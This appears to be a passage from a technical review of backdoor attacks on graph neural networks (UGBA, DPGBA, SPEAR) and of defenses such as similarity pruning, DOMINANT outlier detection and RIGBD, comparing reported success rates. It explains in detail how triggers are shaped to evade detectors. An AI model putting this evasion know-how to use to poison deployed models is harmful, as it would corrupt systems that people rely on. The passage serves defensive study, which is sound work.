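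*Graph as a feature* (2024) defines a node's class homophily as the share of its neighbors that have the same label, so the measure ignores features. Most conventional measures of homophily are of this type, according to *What Is Missing In Homophily?* (2024). Chen, Yang and colleagues use features instead because attackers rarely know all the labels.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Node $v$ has features (1, 0) and two neighbors, each with four links. The neighbors have features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and one of them is in the same class as $v$. The attacker attaches a trigger node to $v$ with features (0, 1) and no other links.

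| Measure | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Edge similarity | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 and 0 |
| Node-level homophily of $v$ | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Class homophily of $v$ | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Before the attack, the neighbors' differences from $v$ cancel out, so the node-level score is perfect although neither edge is. Afterward, edge similarity identifies the culprit, while the node-level score only indicates that something about the neighborhood has changed. The node-level drop is this large because the trigger has a single link and so counts twice as much as each real neighbor. With equal weights, the score would be 0.89. (The trigger has no true class, so the last row counts it as a mismatch.)

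#### Do UGBA's triggers meet their own constraint?

Node-level homophily can't be lower than the similarity of the node's least similar edge, as long as that similarity isn't negative. So if all of UGBA's trigger edges have a similarity of at least 0.5, its trigger nodes must have a node-level homophily of at least 0.5 too. Pan and Chen measured the following averages.

| Dataset | $T$ in the original UGBA | Clean nodes | UGBA's trigger nodes | GTA's trigger nodes |
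|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.158 | −0.117 |
| Pubmed | 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.202 | −0.046 |
| Flickr | 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.277 | −0.106 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.8 | 0.835 | 0.800 | −0.101 |

UGBA's triggers are much closer to clean nodes than GTA's, but only those on OGB-arxiv reach the original $T$. Pan and Chen may have used other settings, or the generator may have incurred some penalty because this made the attack stronger.

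On Pubmed, some trigger nodes may also have had no links. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* that the trigger node attached to each Pubmed target had only one link, to the target itself, so the trigger's other two nodes can't influence the prediction. If those two aren't linked to each other either, and isolated nodes count as zero, the attached node's score would be about 0.61. This explanation doesn't fit Cora, where attached trigger nodes had 2.7 links on average.

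Falling short of $T$ does little harm to the attack on Cora, because Prune's cutoff there is only about 0.1. Meeting $T$ might even make the attack easier to detect, since the average clean node scores 0.177 and an edge with a similarity of 0.5 would be unusually high. Prune doesn't remove edges for being too similar, but a filter that removed outliers in both directions might catch them.

### When neighbors differ

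Prune requires trigger edges to connect less similar nodes than nearly all genuine edges do. This can hold even when the average similarity between neighbors is low, as on Cora.

Graphs whose neighbors belong to different classes needn't be a problem either. Chen, Yang and colleagues list both kinds of homophily for several graphs:

| Graph | Class homophily | Average node-level homophily |
|---|---|---|
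| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Reddit | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Computers (products bought together) | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Chameleon | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Squirrel | 0.23 | 0.58 |

In Chameleon and Squirrel, most neighbors belong to different classes, yet their features are more similar than those of neighbors in Reddit. Class homophily therefore doesn't reliably show whether feature similarity will separate triggers from genuine neighbors.

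Chen, Yang and colleagues' value for Cora is more than three times Pan and Chen's 0.177. They used a refined version of the dataset and transformed its features, and they may also have weighted neighbors differently. A similarity threshold from one study therefore can't be reused in another, even when both nominally use the same graph.

Defending Chameleon and Squirrel may still reduce clean accuracy more than defending Cora and OGB-arxiv. On the clean graphs, the best similarity-based defense was 3.3 points less accurate than the best model in the wider group of robust networks on Chameleon and 6.6 points less accurate on Squirrel. On Cora and OGB-arxiv, the gap was at most half a point. These comparisons are between different networks, so they only suggest that the filter itself causes the loss. HAO made attacks on Chameleon and Squirrel more effective against similarity-based defenses,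 though it helped less on Squirrel.

Heterogeneous graphs are a harder case because the features of an author node and a paper node may not be comparable, and low similarity is then weak evidence against an edge between them. Gao and colleagues nevertheless report that defenses that perturb edges noticeably weakened HeteroHBA, their attack on these graphs.

Step 2 can fail as well. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) describes an attack that connects real users from other graphs to the target graph without optimizing their features. The attack hardly changed node-level homophily, and no altered test graph had lower homophily than the training graphs. SBA-Samp also copies real features but fails against Prune on OGB-arxiv. Reusing real features apparently helps only when unrelated nodes already resemble each other or when the check is too coarse to identify single edges.

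### What pruning costs

Dai and colleagues call the effect of pruning on accuracy negligible. The table shows the drop in clean accuracy from pruning, in percentage points, with negative numbers for gains. The results for backdoored graphs are averages over four attacks in each study.

| Dataset | Clean graph, Dai and colleagues | Backdoored graphs, Dai and colleagues | Backdoored graphs, Pan and Chen |
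|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Pubmed | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Flickr | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

"Negligible" is right for Pubmed but not for Flickr, where accuracy on the clean graph fell from 46.40% to 43.02%, a loss of about 7% of the model's correct predictions. A platform would lose this accuracy all the time, whether or not anyone had attacked it.

The accuracy lost to pruning on Cora is less certain. After pruning, models trained on backdoored graphs were about three points more accurate than models trained on the clean graph, and poisoning shouldn't improve accuracy. The clean-graph figures for Prune and Prune+LD are also identical on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, although discarding labels should change the results at least slightly. The two studies roughly agree on the smaller losses on backdoored graphs, which are probably closer to the truth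 for Cora and OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues' code includes a script for the clean-graph tests, so others can check the figures.

The filter may do more harm on Flickr because it removes more than a tenth of the edges there. Its threshold on Flickr was about 0.4, while the average clean node scores only 0.32 in Pan and Chen's measurements, though the two studies may have processed the features differently.

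### Does similarity weaken the trigger?

In the linearized network, a trigger with features $x_u$ pushes its target node toward the target class $t$ and away from class $c$ in proportion to $x_u(w_t - w_c)$. If the norm of $x_u$ is fixed, the push depends on the angle between $x_u$ and $w_t - w_c$. A trigger that has to resemble its target node can't align its features fully with $w_t - w_c$.

Suppose the target's features are at 100° to that direction, so they lean slightly toward $c$. An unconstrained trigger can align with the direction exactly. With $T = 0.5$, the trigger must be within 60° of the target, so it can get no closer than 40° to the ideal direction, which gives at most 77% of the full push. With $T = 0.8$, it must be within 37° of the target, and the maximum falls to 45%. When $T$ is above about 0.985, an attached trigger node can only push the wrong way.

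Cosine similarity ignores the size of the features, so the attacker can recover the lost push by making them larger, by a factor of 1.3 for $T = 0.5$ and 2.2 for $T = 0.8$. Zhang and Dai observe that UGBA's triggers do grow large. Unless $T$ is very high, a similarity constraint limits the push only if something else limits the size of the features.

Some targets also require less similar triggers than others. For a simplified two-class network, Chen, Yang and colleagues show that the trigger must be less similar to the target if the target has many neighbors, resembles them closely, or has features that clearly indicate its class. Their result applies to a model that the attacker hasn't poisoned. Poisoning can change $w_t$ and so turn the ideal direction toward the triggers.

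But a stricter similarity constraint also makes the backdoor harder to learn, because training on one trigger helps with another only as far as their features overlap. We can split a trigger that just meets the similarity threshold $T$ into a part that copies the target and a part that all triggers share. For two targets with unrelated features, only the shared part overlaps, so the cosine similarity between their triggers is at most $1 - T^2$, which is 0.75 for $T = 0.5$ and 0.36 for $T = 0.8$.

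The shared part can also make the attack detectable. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that UGBA's triggers on Cora resemble each other more than clean nodes do, and that they resemble both their own targets and distant nodes. Comparing trigger nodes with one another could therefore reveal triggers that Prune misses.

A second trigger node is much less constrained because it has to resemble only the first. Its similarity to the target can be as low as 0.28 with $T = 0.8$, and as low as −0.5 with $T = 0.5$. The trigger can therefore contain a node that Prune would have removed if the attacker had linked it to the target directly. On OGB-arxiv, adding a second node raised UGBA's success rate from 77.7% to 94.5% under Prune and from 65.2% to 94.0% under Prune+LD.

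## Keeping trigger nodes inside the normal data distribution

UGBA's similarity constraint limits the direction of a trigger node's feature vector but not its size. If the target has features (1, 0) and the trigger node has (10, 1), their cosine similarity is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995, although the trigger's vector is about ten times as large. The trigger's second feature, which is 0 in the target, is as large as the target's whole feature vector. A trigger can therefore carry a strong signal that its target lacks and still pass a very strict similarity test.

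### Why generators produce unusual triggers

Large trigger features shift the prediction more at test time and also make the backdoor faster to learn. The effect of a training step grows with $\|x_g\|^2$, so a trigger ten times as large makes the first step 100 times as effective. Unusual features also help because there are no honestly labeled nodes with the same features to pull the weights the other way.

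Zhang and Dai call this a shortcut, and a generator trained only for a high success rate will tend to learn it. When they projected Pubmed's features onto two dimensions, the trigger nodes from both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes.

### Outlier detection with DOMINANT

To find such triggers, Zhang and Dai used DOMINANT, a detector from 2019. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. A GCN first turns each node into a short vector. According to *GAD-NR* (2023), another GCN rebuilds the features from these vectors, while the dot product of two nodes' vectors determines whether DOMINANT expects a link between them. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the anomaly score of node $v$ as

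$$\|\hat{x}_v - x_v\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{A}_v - A_v\|_2,$$

where $A_v$ is the node's row in the adjacency matrix, hats mark the rebuilt versions and $\lambda$ sets how much the links count. The autoencoder mostly learns patterns that many nodes share, so unusual nodes get high scores.

Unlike cosine similarity, this score depends on the length of a node's feature vector. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs the trigger (10, 1) in exactly the right direction but with a length of 1, like an ordinary node. The feature error is then about 9.05. For a real node of length 1, even a reconstruction of all zeros would give an error of only 1.

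In the outlier detection (OD) defense, the defender trains DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, discards the 3% of nodes with the highest outlier scores and trains the classifier on the rest. The defender then uses the same detector and cutoff to filter the graph at test time. On Pubmed, 3% of the training graph is about 480 nodes. The attacker adds only 120 trigger nodes, so the defense also removes at least 350 genuine ones. This lowered accuracy on the clean graph only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

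In this first test, with a GCN as the victim's network, OD reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA from 86.6% and 92.3% to zero. SBA-Samp only went from 30.4% to 29.6%, and SBA-Gen from 32.0% to 31.7%. SBA's trigger nodes copy or imitate real features, so they don't stand out, but their success rate is low even without OD. Some of these successes may be nodes that the model would have put in the target class anyway.

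The exact zeros are suspicious, because even a clean model puts some nodes in the target class by mistake. When Liu and colleagues used their own defense to remove the attached trigger nodes on Pubmed, the model still put 3.8% of the targets in that class. Zhang and Dai may have counted every removed trigger as a failed attack.

### How DPGBA works

Zhang and Dai's own attack, DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack), picks its poisoned nodes at random and uses the same kind of generator as UGBA, but trains it in a new way.

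#### A detector that trains against the generator

DPGBA trains a second GCN, the detector $f_d$, to estimate the probability that a node is real. The generator and the detector have opposite goals:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\max_{\theta_d}\; \mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big),$$

where $\theta_g$ and $\theta_d$ are their parameters, $V_s$ is a set of real nodes and the second sum covers the triggers. This is the setup of a generative adversarial network, best known for producing realistic images. If the detector gives a trigger a 10% chance of being real, the trigger adds $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ to the sum. Raising that chance to 50% lowers the term to −0.69, so the generator reduces its loss by making triggers more convincing. The detector gets 20 updates for each update of the generator.

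#### Typical nodes as the standard

Real datasets contain outliers, and if the detector learned to accept them, the generator could imitate them. DPGBA therefore runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and includes a node in $V_s$ only if its reconstruction error is below $\mu + \gamma\delta$, where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\delta$ the standard deviation. Zhang and Dai set $\gamma$ to 1 on Cora and 0.01 on the other datasets. If the errors followed a normal distribution, this would keep 84% of the nodes in Cora and about half in the other datasets.

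They describe these as nodes with errors close to the mean, but the rule sets no lower limit on error, so it also accepts nodes that are unusually easy to reconstruct. The rule also defines normality using the same detector that later serves as the main defense.

#### Making triggered nodes alike

Normal-looking triggers are harder to learn, and Zhang and Dai found that the detector alone left the attack weaker than GTA and UGBA. They therefore added a loss on $z_v$, the surrogate model's output for node $v$ before the softmax:

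$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\sum_{i,j} S(z_i, z_j) - \sum_i \sum_{j \in V_t} \log \frac{S(z_i, z_j)}{S(z_i, z_j) + \sum_k S(z_i, z_k)}.$$

$S$ is cosine similarity, $i$ runs over triggered nodes, $V_t$ contains the labeled nodes of the target class, and $k$ runs over labeled nodes of other classes. The first part, in which $j$ is also a triggered node, rewards triggers that make the triggered nodes similar to each other under the surrogate. The second part rewards triggers that make them similar to the target class.

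Suppose a triggered node has a similarity of 0.8 to a target-class node and 0.4 to each of two other nodes. The fraction is 0.8/1.6, which gives a penalty of 0.69. If the other two similarities each fall to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.22. The printed formula fails for some negative similarities because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Losses of this kind usually exponentiate the similarities first, and a working implementation needs this or a similar step.

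#### More weight on difficult targets

The main attack loss multiplies each node's classification loss by $e^{-p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class once the trigger is attached. The weight falls from 1 when the trigger fails completely ($p_v = 0$) to about 0.37 when it succeeds completely ($p_v = 1$).

Ordinary classification loss already favors difficult nodes through the factor $1-p_v$, so a node with $p_v = 0.1$ has nine times the influence of a node with $p_v = 0.9$. The extra weight raises this ratio to about 20.

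The generator's full objective is $\mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\mathcal{L}_D + \beta\mathcal{L}_E$, where $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the weighted attack loss. Training takes about a minute on OGB-arxiv, 19 seconds longer than for UGBA.

### Results with and without outlier detection

The table shows attack success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. OD reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA to zero on all four datasets, so the last two columns compare DPGBA with SBA-Gen, the stronger SBA variant.

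| Dataset | GTA, no defense | UGBA, no defense | DPGBA, no defense | SBA-Gen, OD | DPGBA, OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 44.1% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 33.5% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 0% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 42.3% | 92.4% |

DPGBA's attack success rate drops by less than three points under OD and stays above 90% against each of the three networks. Clean accuracy remains within half a point of its value on the clean graph. On Flickr, the older attacks' success rates stayed near zero under OD at every budget from 40 to 200 poisoned nodes.

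Zhang and Dai also plotted the reconstruction errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. DPGBA's trigger nodes have errors close to the mean for clean nodes, so they pass a filter that removes the 3% of nodes with the highest errors. But the errors of clean nodes are much more spread out, so a group of nodes whose errors are all near the mean is unusual.

#### Which parts matter

In ablations on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, Zhang and Dai removed the detector, the loss $\mathcal{L}_E$ or both. Without the detector, the attack still worked on an undefended model, but OD eliminated almost all of its triggers. Without $\mathcal{L}_E$, the attack did worse both with and without OD. These results suggest that both main components help the attack. The ablations don't cover the choice of typical nodes or the extra weight on difficult targets, so we can't tell whether either matters.

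#### Other detectors

DPGBA might have learned to get past only DOMINANT, so Zhang and Dai also tested it against five other detectors. The table shows success rates against a GCN, and its descriptions of the detectors are based on *GAD-NR*.

| Detector | Method | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.7% | 92.3% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| DOMINANT | Rebuilds features and links with a GCN | 94.4% | 91.2% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
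| DONE | Learns anomaly scores together with node representations | 94.3% | 90.9% | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| AdONE | Variant of DONE | 95.7% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| AnomalyDAE | Uses separate autoencoders for links and features | 96.4% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| GAAN | Learns to tell real graphs from generated ones | 96.8% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 94.9% |
| CONAD | Learns from altered copies of the graph | 96.6% | 91.3% | 98.5% | 94.7% |

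No detector lowers the success rate by more than 3.4 points. DPGBA evidently isn't tailored to DOMINANT, the most effective detector on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

But the six detectors have a lot in common. They all assign a score to each node, and several use reconstruction, which *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) criticizes as too generic an objective. The paper adds that methods like DOMINANT are unsuitable for large graphs because they need the full adjacency matrix. For OGB-arxiv, that matrix has 28.7 billion entries. A test that compares suspicious nodes with one another would pose a different challenge.

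### The price of looking normal

Zhang and Dai's tests of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on Flickr show a trade-off between normality and attack strength, although DPGBA's success rates suggest that looking normal barely weakens the attack. Without a defense, raising $\alpha$, the weight on looking normal, made the attack weaker, while raising $\beta$, the weight on making triggered nodes alike, made it stronger. Under OD, the attack needed an $\alpha$ of at least 1 and a $\beta$ of similar size. The attacker therefore has to make the triggered nodes more alike to offset the strength lost by making them look normal.

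Keeping trigger nodes inside the normal data distribution can also require using more of them. Yang and colleagues varied the size of DPGBA's triggers on Cora with ten poisoned nodes and no defense. They also tested a clean-label version of DPGBA.

| Nodes per trigger | Success rate | Clean accuracy | Success rate, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 83.0% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 82.7% | 80.3% |
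| 3 | 92.4% | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 97.7% |

On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA learned to link all three trigger nodes to the target. For a target with two other neighbors, this more than doubles the trigger's total influence weight, which makes up for smaller features. On Cora, it linked only one trigger node, which barely raises the total weight, so the gain there must have another cause.

The trade-off is clearest for single-node, clean-label triggers. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, UGBA succeeded 92.2% of the time, DPGBA 53.7%, and a version with both constraints 21.6%. Even with 160 poisoned nodes, the combined version reached only 49.0%. UGBA can make up for its restricted direction with larger feature values, and DPGBA can choose a direction unlike the target's, but an attacker who must satisfy both constraints has much less freedom.

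Liu and colleagues also combined the two attacks, apparently with larger triggers, and report success rates of 86% to 99% on four datasets. On Cora without a defense, they report the same success rate (96.31%) and clean accuracy (80%) for the combined attack as for DPGBA alone. Either the added constraint had no effect on Cora or the figures contain a copying error.

#### A limit on any backdoor

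Making the trigger nodes normal is possible only because the constraint leaves out the rest of the receptive field. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean nodes' receptive fields and $Q$ the distribution of triggered ones. For any model $f$,

$$\Pr_Q(f = y_t) - \Pr_P(f = y_t) \le d(P, Q),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds because "the model predicts the target class" is one such event. If clean nodes get the target class 10% of the time and triggered nodes 90% of the time, the distance is at least 0.8. A backdoor can't succeed if triggered receptive fields follow the same distribution as clean ones.

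Even so, each triggered node could resemble a naturally occurring node of the target class, so that only the number of such nodes would be unusual. But attaching a trigger doesn't change the target node's own features, so the node will often resemble one class while its new neighbor indicates another.

### Normal nodes in abnormal combinations

Suppose half the papers in a citation network are about chemistry, with features (1, 0), and half are about law, with features (0, 1). Papers cite only others in their own field. An attacker attaches chemistry triggers to law papers and law triggers to an equal number of chemistry papers. The trigger nodes' features have exactly the same distribution as those of real papers, but no edge in the clean graph connects a chemistry paper to a law paper.

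DPGBA's constraint allows this because its loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ is defined for the trigger without its target, even though the detector is a GCN and could take neighbors into account. The table shows Pan and Chen's measurements of how similar the nodes are to their combined neighbors.

| Dataset | Clean nodes | DPGBA's trigger nodes | DPGBA's poisoned nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.177 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
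| Pubmed | 0.265 | 0.004 | 0.178 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | −0.103 | 0.272 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.835 | 0.091 | 0.525 |

On Flickr, the trigger nodes match their neighbors about as poorly as those of GTA, which has no constraint. On OGB-arxiv, they score 0.091, compared with an average of 0.835 for clean nodes.

Pan and Chen use this mismatch in their detector, an autoencoder that rebuilds each node's features and those of its neighborhood and checks whether the two agree. On OGB-arxiv, their defense cut DPGBA's success rate to 0.06%. The rate rose to 78.5% without the neighborhood reconstruction and to 79.3% without the agreement check, but only to 0.08% without the reconstruction of the node's own features. For DPGBA, then, nearly all the useful evidence is in how a node relates to its neighbors.

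#### Too much alike

The trigger nodes are also abnormal as a group. Liu and colleagues found that almost all of DPGBA's attached trigger nodes on Cora have nearly the same features. On Pubmed, each trigger node has exactly three links. The loss $\mathcal{L}_E$ may encourage this uniformity, but it can't be the only cause, because GTA's triggers are nearly identical too.

DBSCAN, which clusters points by density, can easily find such repetition. Liu and colleagues flag a dense cluster if its nodes also have nearly the same degree. Their full method found all of DPGBA's attached trigger nodes in the training graphs of six datasets, while OD found none of them. At least 95% of the nodes the full method flagged were triggers. An attacker could try to evade the degree check by giving different triggers different numbers of links, but the experiments only changed this number for all triggers at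 once.

Repetition may also help explain why DPGBA passes OD. The defender trains the autoencoder on the poisoned graph, and Liu and colleagues warn that the autoencoder can then learn to rebuild a trigger that appears many times. Repetition isn't enough by itself, since GTA's triggers also repeat and still have high reconstruction errors in Zhang and Dai's tests, probably because of their size.

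Yang and colleagues use this weakness to detect trigger nodes. Their autoencoder hides a node's features and predicts them from its surroundings, and they treat nodes with unusually low prediction error as suspicious. With this signal alone, they found every DPGBA trigger node on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr, and 86.6% of them on OGB-arxiv.

This need not contradict Pan and Chen's finding that the trigger nodes fit their neighbors badly, since features can be predictable without being similar. If the same three dissimilar nodes appear together in every trigger, an autoencoder can learn to infer one node's features from those of the other two.

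### Attempts to do better

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the attack by penalizing triggers for resembling one another, using several penalty weights. On Pubmed, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defense, but their method continued to detect the triggers. On Cora, the strongest penalty cut the undefended success rate to 59.4% and clean accuracy to 70.7%.

In one setting on Cora, the attack appears to have beaten the defense, with a success rate of 81.8% after filtering. But the same row lists 94.8% of the targets as recovered, and at least one of these numbers must be wrong, because a target that still gets the attacker's class can't count as recovered.

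HeteroHBA, Gao and colleagues' attack on graphs with several node types, adjusts the statistics of its trigger features to match clean data. To reduce repeated link patterns, it also penalizes triggers whose links are too similar, but only beyond a certain point, so that the penalty doesn't disrupt early training. Neither measure requires a trigger's features to suit the particular nodes it connects to.

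Yang and colleagues came closest to testing that requirement by replacing DPGBA's detector with their own defense model, which predicts nodes from their surroundings. Without a defense, the resulting attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on Cora, but clean accuracy fell to 71.6%, from 80.7% with ordinary DPGBA. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the initial detection, but the third remained too predictable, and detecting it exposed the other two.

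## How the constraints fare against defenses they were not built for

UGBA and DPGBA are each designed to evade one filter, but a defender may use a different one. UGBA's triggers resemble their targets, so they evade Prune, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes. DPGBA's trigger nodes look normal on their own, so they evade outlier detection (OD).

Ding and colleagues tested each attack against several defenses in their paper introducing SPEAR, an attack that writes its trigger into a few of a node's own features. The table shows the attacks' success rates on OGB-arxiv, with GTA as an example of an attack without constraints.

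| Defense | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 97.39% | 94.65% | 96.95% |
| Prune | 0.00% | 94.81% | 0.00% | 98.66% |
| OD | 0.00% | 10.29% | 92.84% | 88.92% |
| RIGBD | 53.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 96.20% |
| GNNGuard | 0.94% | 97.29% | 91.22% | 97.64% |
| RobustGCN | 86.86% | 94.93% | 89.90% | 95.99% |

UGBA evades Prune but not OD, and DPGBA evades OD but not Prune. RIGBD, which ignores features and tests whether a prediction depends on particular edges, stops both. SPEAR is the only attack that withstands every defense in the table.

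The results on Cora and Pubmed are similar but less clear-cut. OD reduces UGBA's success rate to 0% on Cora and 20.8% on Pubmed. Prune reduces DPGBA's success rate to 17.0% on Cora but only to 64.3% on Pubmed.

Ding and colleagues, who proposed SPEAR, tested it against three backdoor defenses (Prune, OD and RIGBD), all designed for attached triggers. They adjusted SPEAR to each defense. On OGB-arxiv, the weight on keeping a node close to its original features was 0.1 without a defense, 5 under Prune and RIGBD, and 15 under OD. They also doubled the share of poisoned nodes from 0.5% to 1% under OD and RIGBD, but not under Prune. The other attacks got the same share of poisoned nodes, but Ding and colleagues don't report adjusting those attacks' constraints in the same way. SPEAR's results therefore come from several versions of the attack, each fitted to a defense that a real attacker might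 not know about.

The apparent sign error in SPEAR's similarity term also matters more with a weight of 15. A trigger that rotates a node's feature vector by 90° changes the term by log 16 (2.77), compared with less than 0.1 in the undefended test. If the code has the same error as the paper, the setting meant to hide the trigger from OD would make it more conspicuous.

### RIGBD: does the prediction depend on an edge?

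*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024), from the same group as DPGBA, introduces RIGBD. The defender trains a network on the poisoned graph, then repeatedly removes a random half of the edges and records each node's prediction. The defender treats nodes whose predictions change sharply between rounds as suspicious, infers the target class from them, and retrains the network to be less confident when it assigns them to that class.

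An ordinary node usually has several neighbors that support the same class, so losing half of them has little effect on its prediction. A poisoned node's target-class prediction depends on the trigger, so removing the trigger's edge tends to return the prediction to the node's original class.

Suppose $m$ edges connect the trigger to the node, any one of them is enough to activate it, and each round removes every edge with probability $\beta$. The trigger is then inactive with probability $\beta^m$. If the target class has probability 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, the variance of that probability is

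$$\beta^m(1-\beta^m).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the variance is 0.25 for one trigger edge, 0.19 for two and 0.11 for three. The chance that at least one of ten rounds removes every trigger edge is 99.9% for one edge, 94% for two and 74% for three. For three edges, 20 rounds raise the chance to 93%.

If a trigger were attached by two edges, removing edges one at a time would be less effective, because the remaining edge would keep the backdoor active. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* tested DPGBA on OGB-arxiv with two edges between each trigger and its node, and still found high variance for most poisoned nodes.

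#### Why similar or normal features don't help

The trigger's features don't appear in this calculation. However similar or normal they are, the trigger has to change the prediction for the attack to work. The attacker also wants the node to get its ordinary class without the trigger, so detaching the trigger should change the prediction back, unless a clean model would have chosen the target class anyway. RIGBD tests for this change in prediction.

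A change in prediction does not always identify a poisoned node. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned node already belongs to the target class, so its prediction may stay the same without the trigger. A network can also memorize a poisoned node and keep predicting the false label after the trigger is removed. Some ordinary nodes have neighbors from several classes, so their predictions may change too.

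#### RIGBD's results vary widely

Pan and Chen and Yang and colleagues also tested RIGBD, with very different results. The table shows the attack success rates that remained.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes, Pan and Chen | Poisoned nodes, Yang and colleagues | UGBA, Pan and Chen | UGBA, Yang and colleagues | DPGBA, Pan and Chen | DPGBA, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 10 | 13.21% | 92.53% | 12.40% | 75.48% |
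| Pubmed | 160 | 40 | 11.76% | 95.48% | 1.61% | 95.88% |
| Flickr | 160 | 160 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.81% | 85.66% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 565 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 61.48% |

For UGBA, the two studies disagree only where Yang and colleagues poisoned fewer nodes. Ding and colleagues' result on Cora, a 29.3% success rate with about 22 poisoned nodes, fits this pattern. Fewer poisoned nodes may be easier to memorize individually, which would hide them from RIGBD. But the number of poisoned nodes can't explain DPGBA's results on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where the two studies used the same budgets.

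Yang and colleagues report that UGBA's success rate under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44% when they reduced the poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and a similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. They changed both settings at once, so we can't tell which mattered. They suggest that dense triggers keep working when RIGBD removes some of their edges. This could explain DPGBA's success on OGB-arxiv, where three edges join each trigger to its target, but not on Cora, where only one does.

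RIGBD could in principle find any trigger that depends on an edge, but the 0% scores in the first table don't mean that it does so reliably.

### Why a feature trigger escapes

SPEAR's trigger stays on the node when RIGBD removes edges. Removing edges even strengthens the trigger, because the network then gives more weight to the node's own features. In a graph where every node has 20 neighbors, removing half of each node's edges nearly doubles a node's weight on itself, from 0.048 to 0.091.

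Pan and Chen confirmed that dropping edges around SPEAR's poisoned nodes causes no more variance than dropping them around clean nodes. SPEAR succeeded against RIGBD 62.3% of the time on Cora and 90.0% to 99.99% of the time on the other three datasets.

Randomized smoothing, another defense that Pan and Chen tested, uses the same random edge removal but takes a vote over the resulting predictions. A trigger with one edge is active in about half of the rounds, so the vote should be close to a coin toss. UGBA's success rate was 49.3% on Cora and 50.6% on Pubmed, while SPEAR's was 85.6% and 87.1%.

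#### Surviving a defense is not the same as going unnoticed

SPEAR's high scores don't show that its triggers look normal. Prune only removes edges, as does the version of OD that both Ding and colleagues and Pan and Chen used in their tests. If either defense detects a node with a feature trigger, it disconnects the node but leaves the trigger in place.

The results under Prune fit this explanation. SPEAR's success rate rose in five of the seven comparisons across the two studies, including from 96.56% to 98.91% in Pan and Chen's test on OGB-arxiv. Prune cuts a node's links to neighbors it no longer resembles, which also removes the evidence those neighbors provided against the target class.

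The same may happen under OD. In Pan and Chen's test, SPEAR still succeeded 72.6% of the time on OGB-arxiv, although its poisoned nodes there were far less similar to their neighbors than clean nodes were. Neither study reports how many of SPEAR's nodes OD flagged. That count would directly measure how noticeable the nodes are, whereas the success rate mostly measures whether cutting edges works as a defense.

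### GNNGuard and RobustGCN

GNNGuard and RobustGCN, neither of which was designed for backdoors, change the network instead of filtering the graph beforehand. RobustGCN represents each node as a Gaussian distribution and gives less weight to nodes with high variance.

UGBA's similarity constraint should help it against GNNGuard, which limits the influence of dissimilar neighbors, and it does on OGB-arxiv. DPGBA has no such constraint but also gets past GNNGuard on that dataset, although Prune stops it completely. Both defenses use cosine similarity, so DPGBA's triggers may be similar enough to their neighbors to get past GNNGuard but not to meet Prune's cutoff of about 0.8.

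On other datasets, the two studies report very different results for GNNGuard. On Flickr, it reduced UGBA's success rate to 0% in Pan and Chen's tests but to 97.8% in those of Yang and colleagues. On Cora, DPGBA's success rate against it was 89.4% in Pan and Chen's tests and 18.1% in Yang and colleagues'. An attack's success against GNNGuard is therefore weak evidence for either constraint.

Pan and Chen also found that GNNGuard, a defense designed for edges, lowers SPEAR's success rate to 52.6% on Cora, 70.1% on Pubmed and 44.9% on Flickr, but not on OGB-arxiv. This is surprising, because reducing the neighbors' influence should strengthen a feature trigger.

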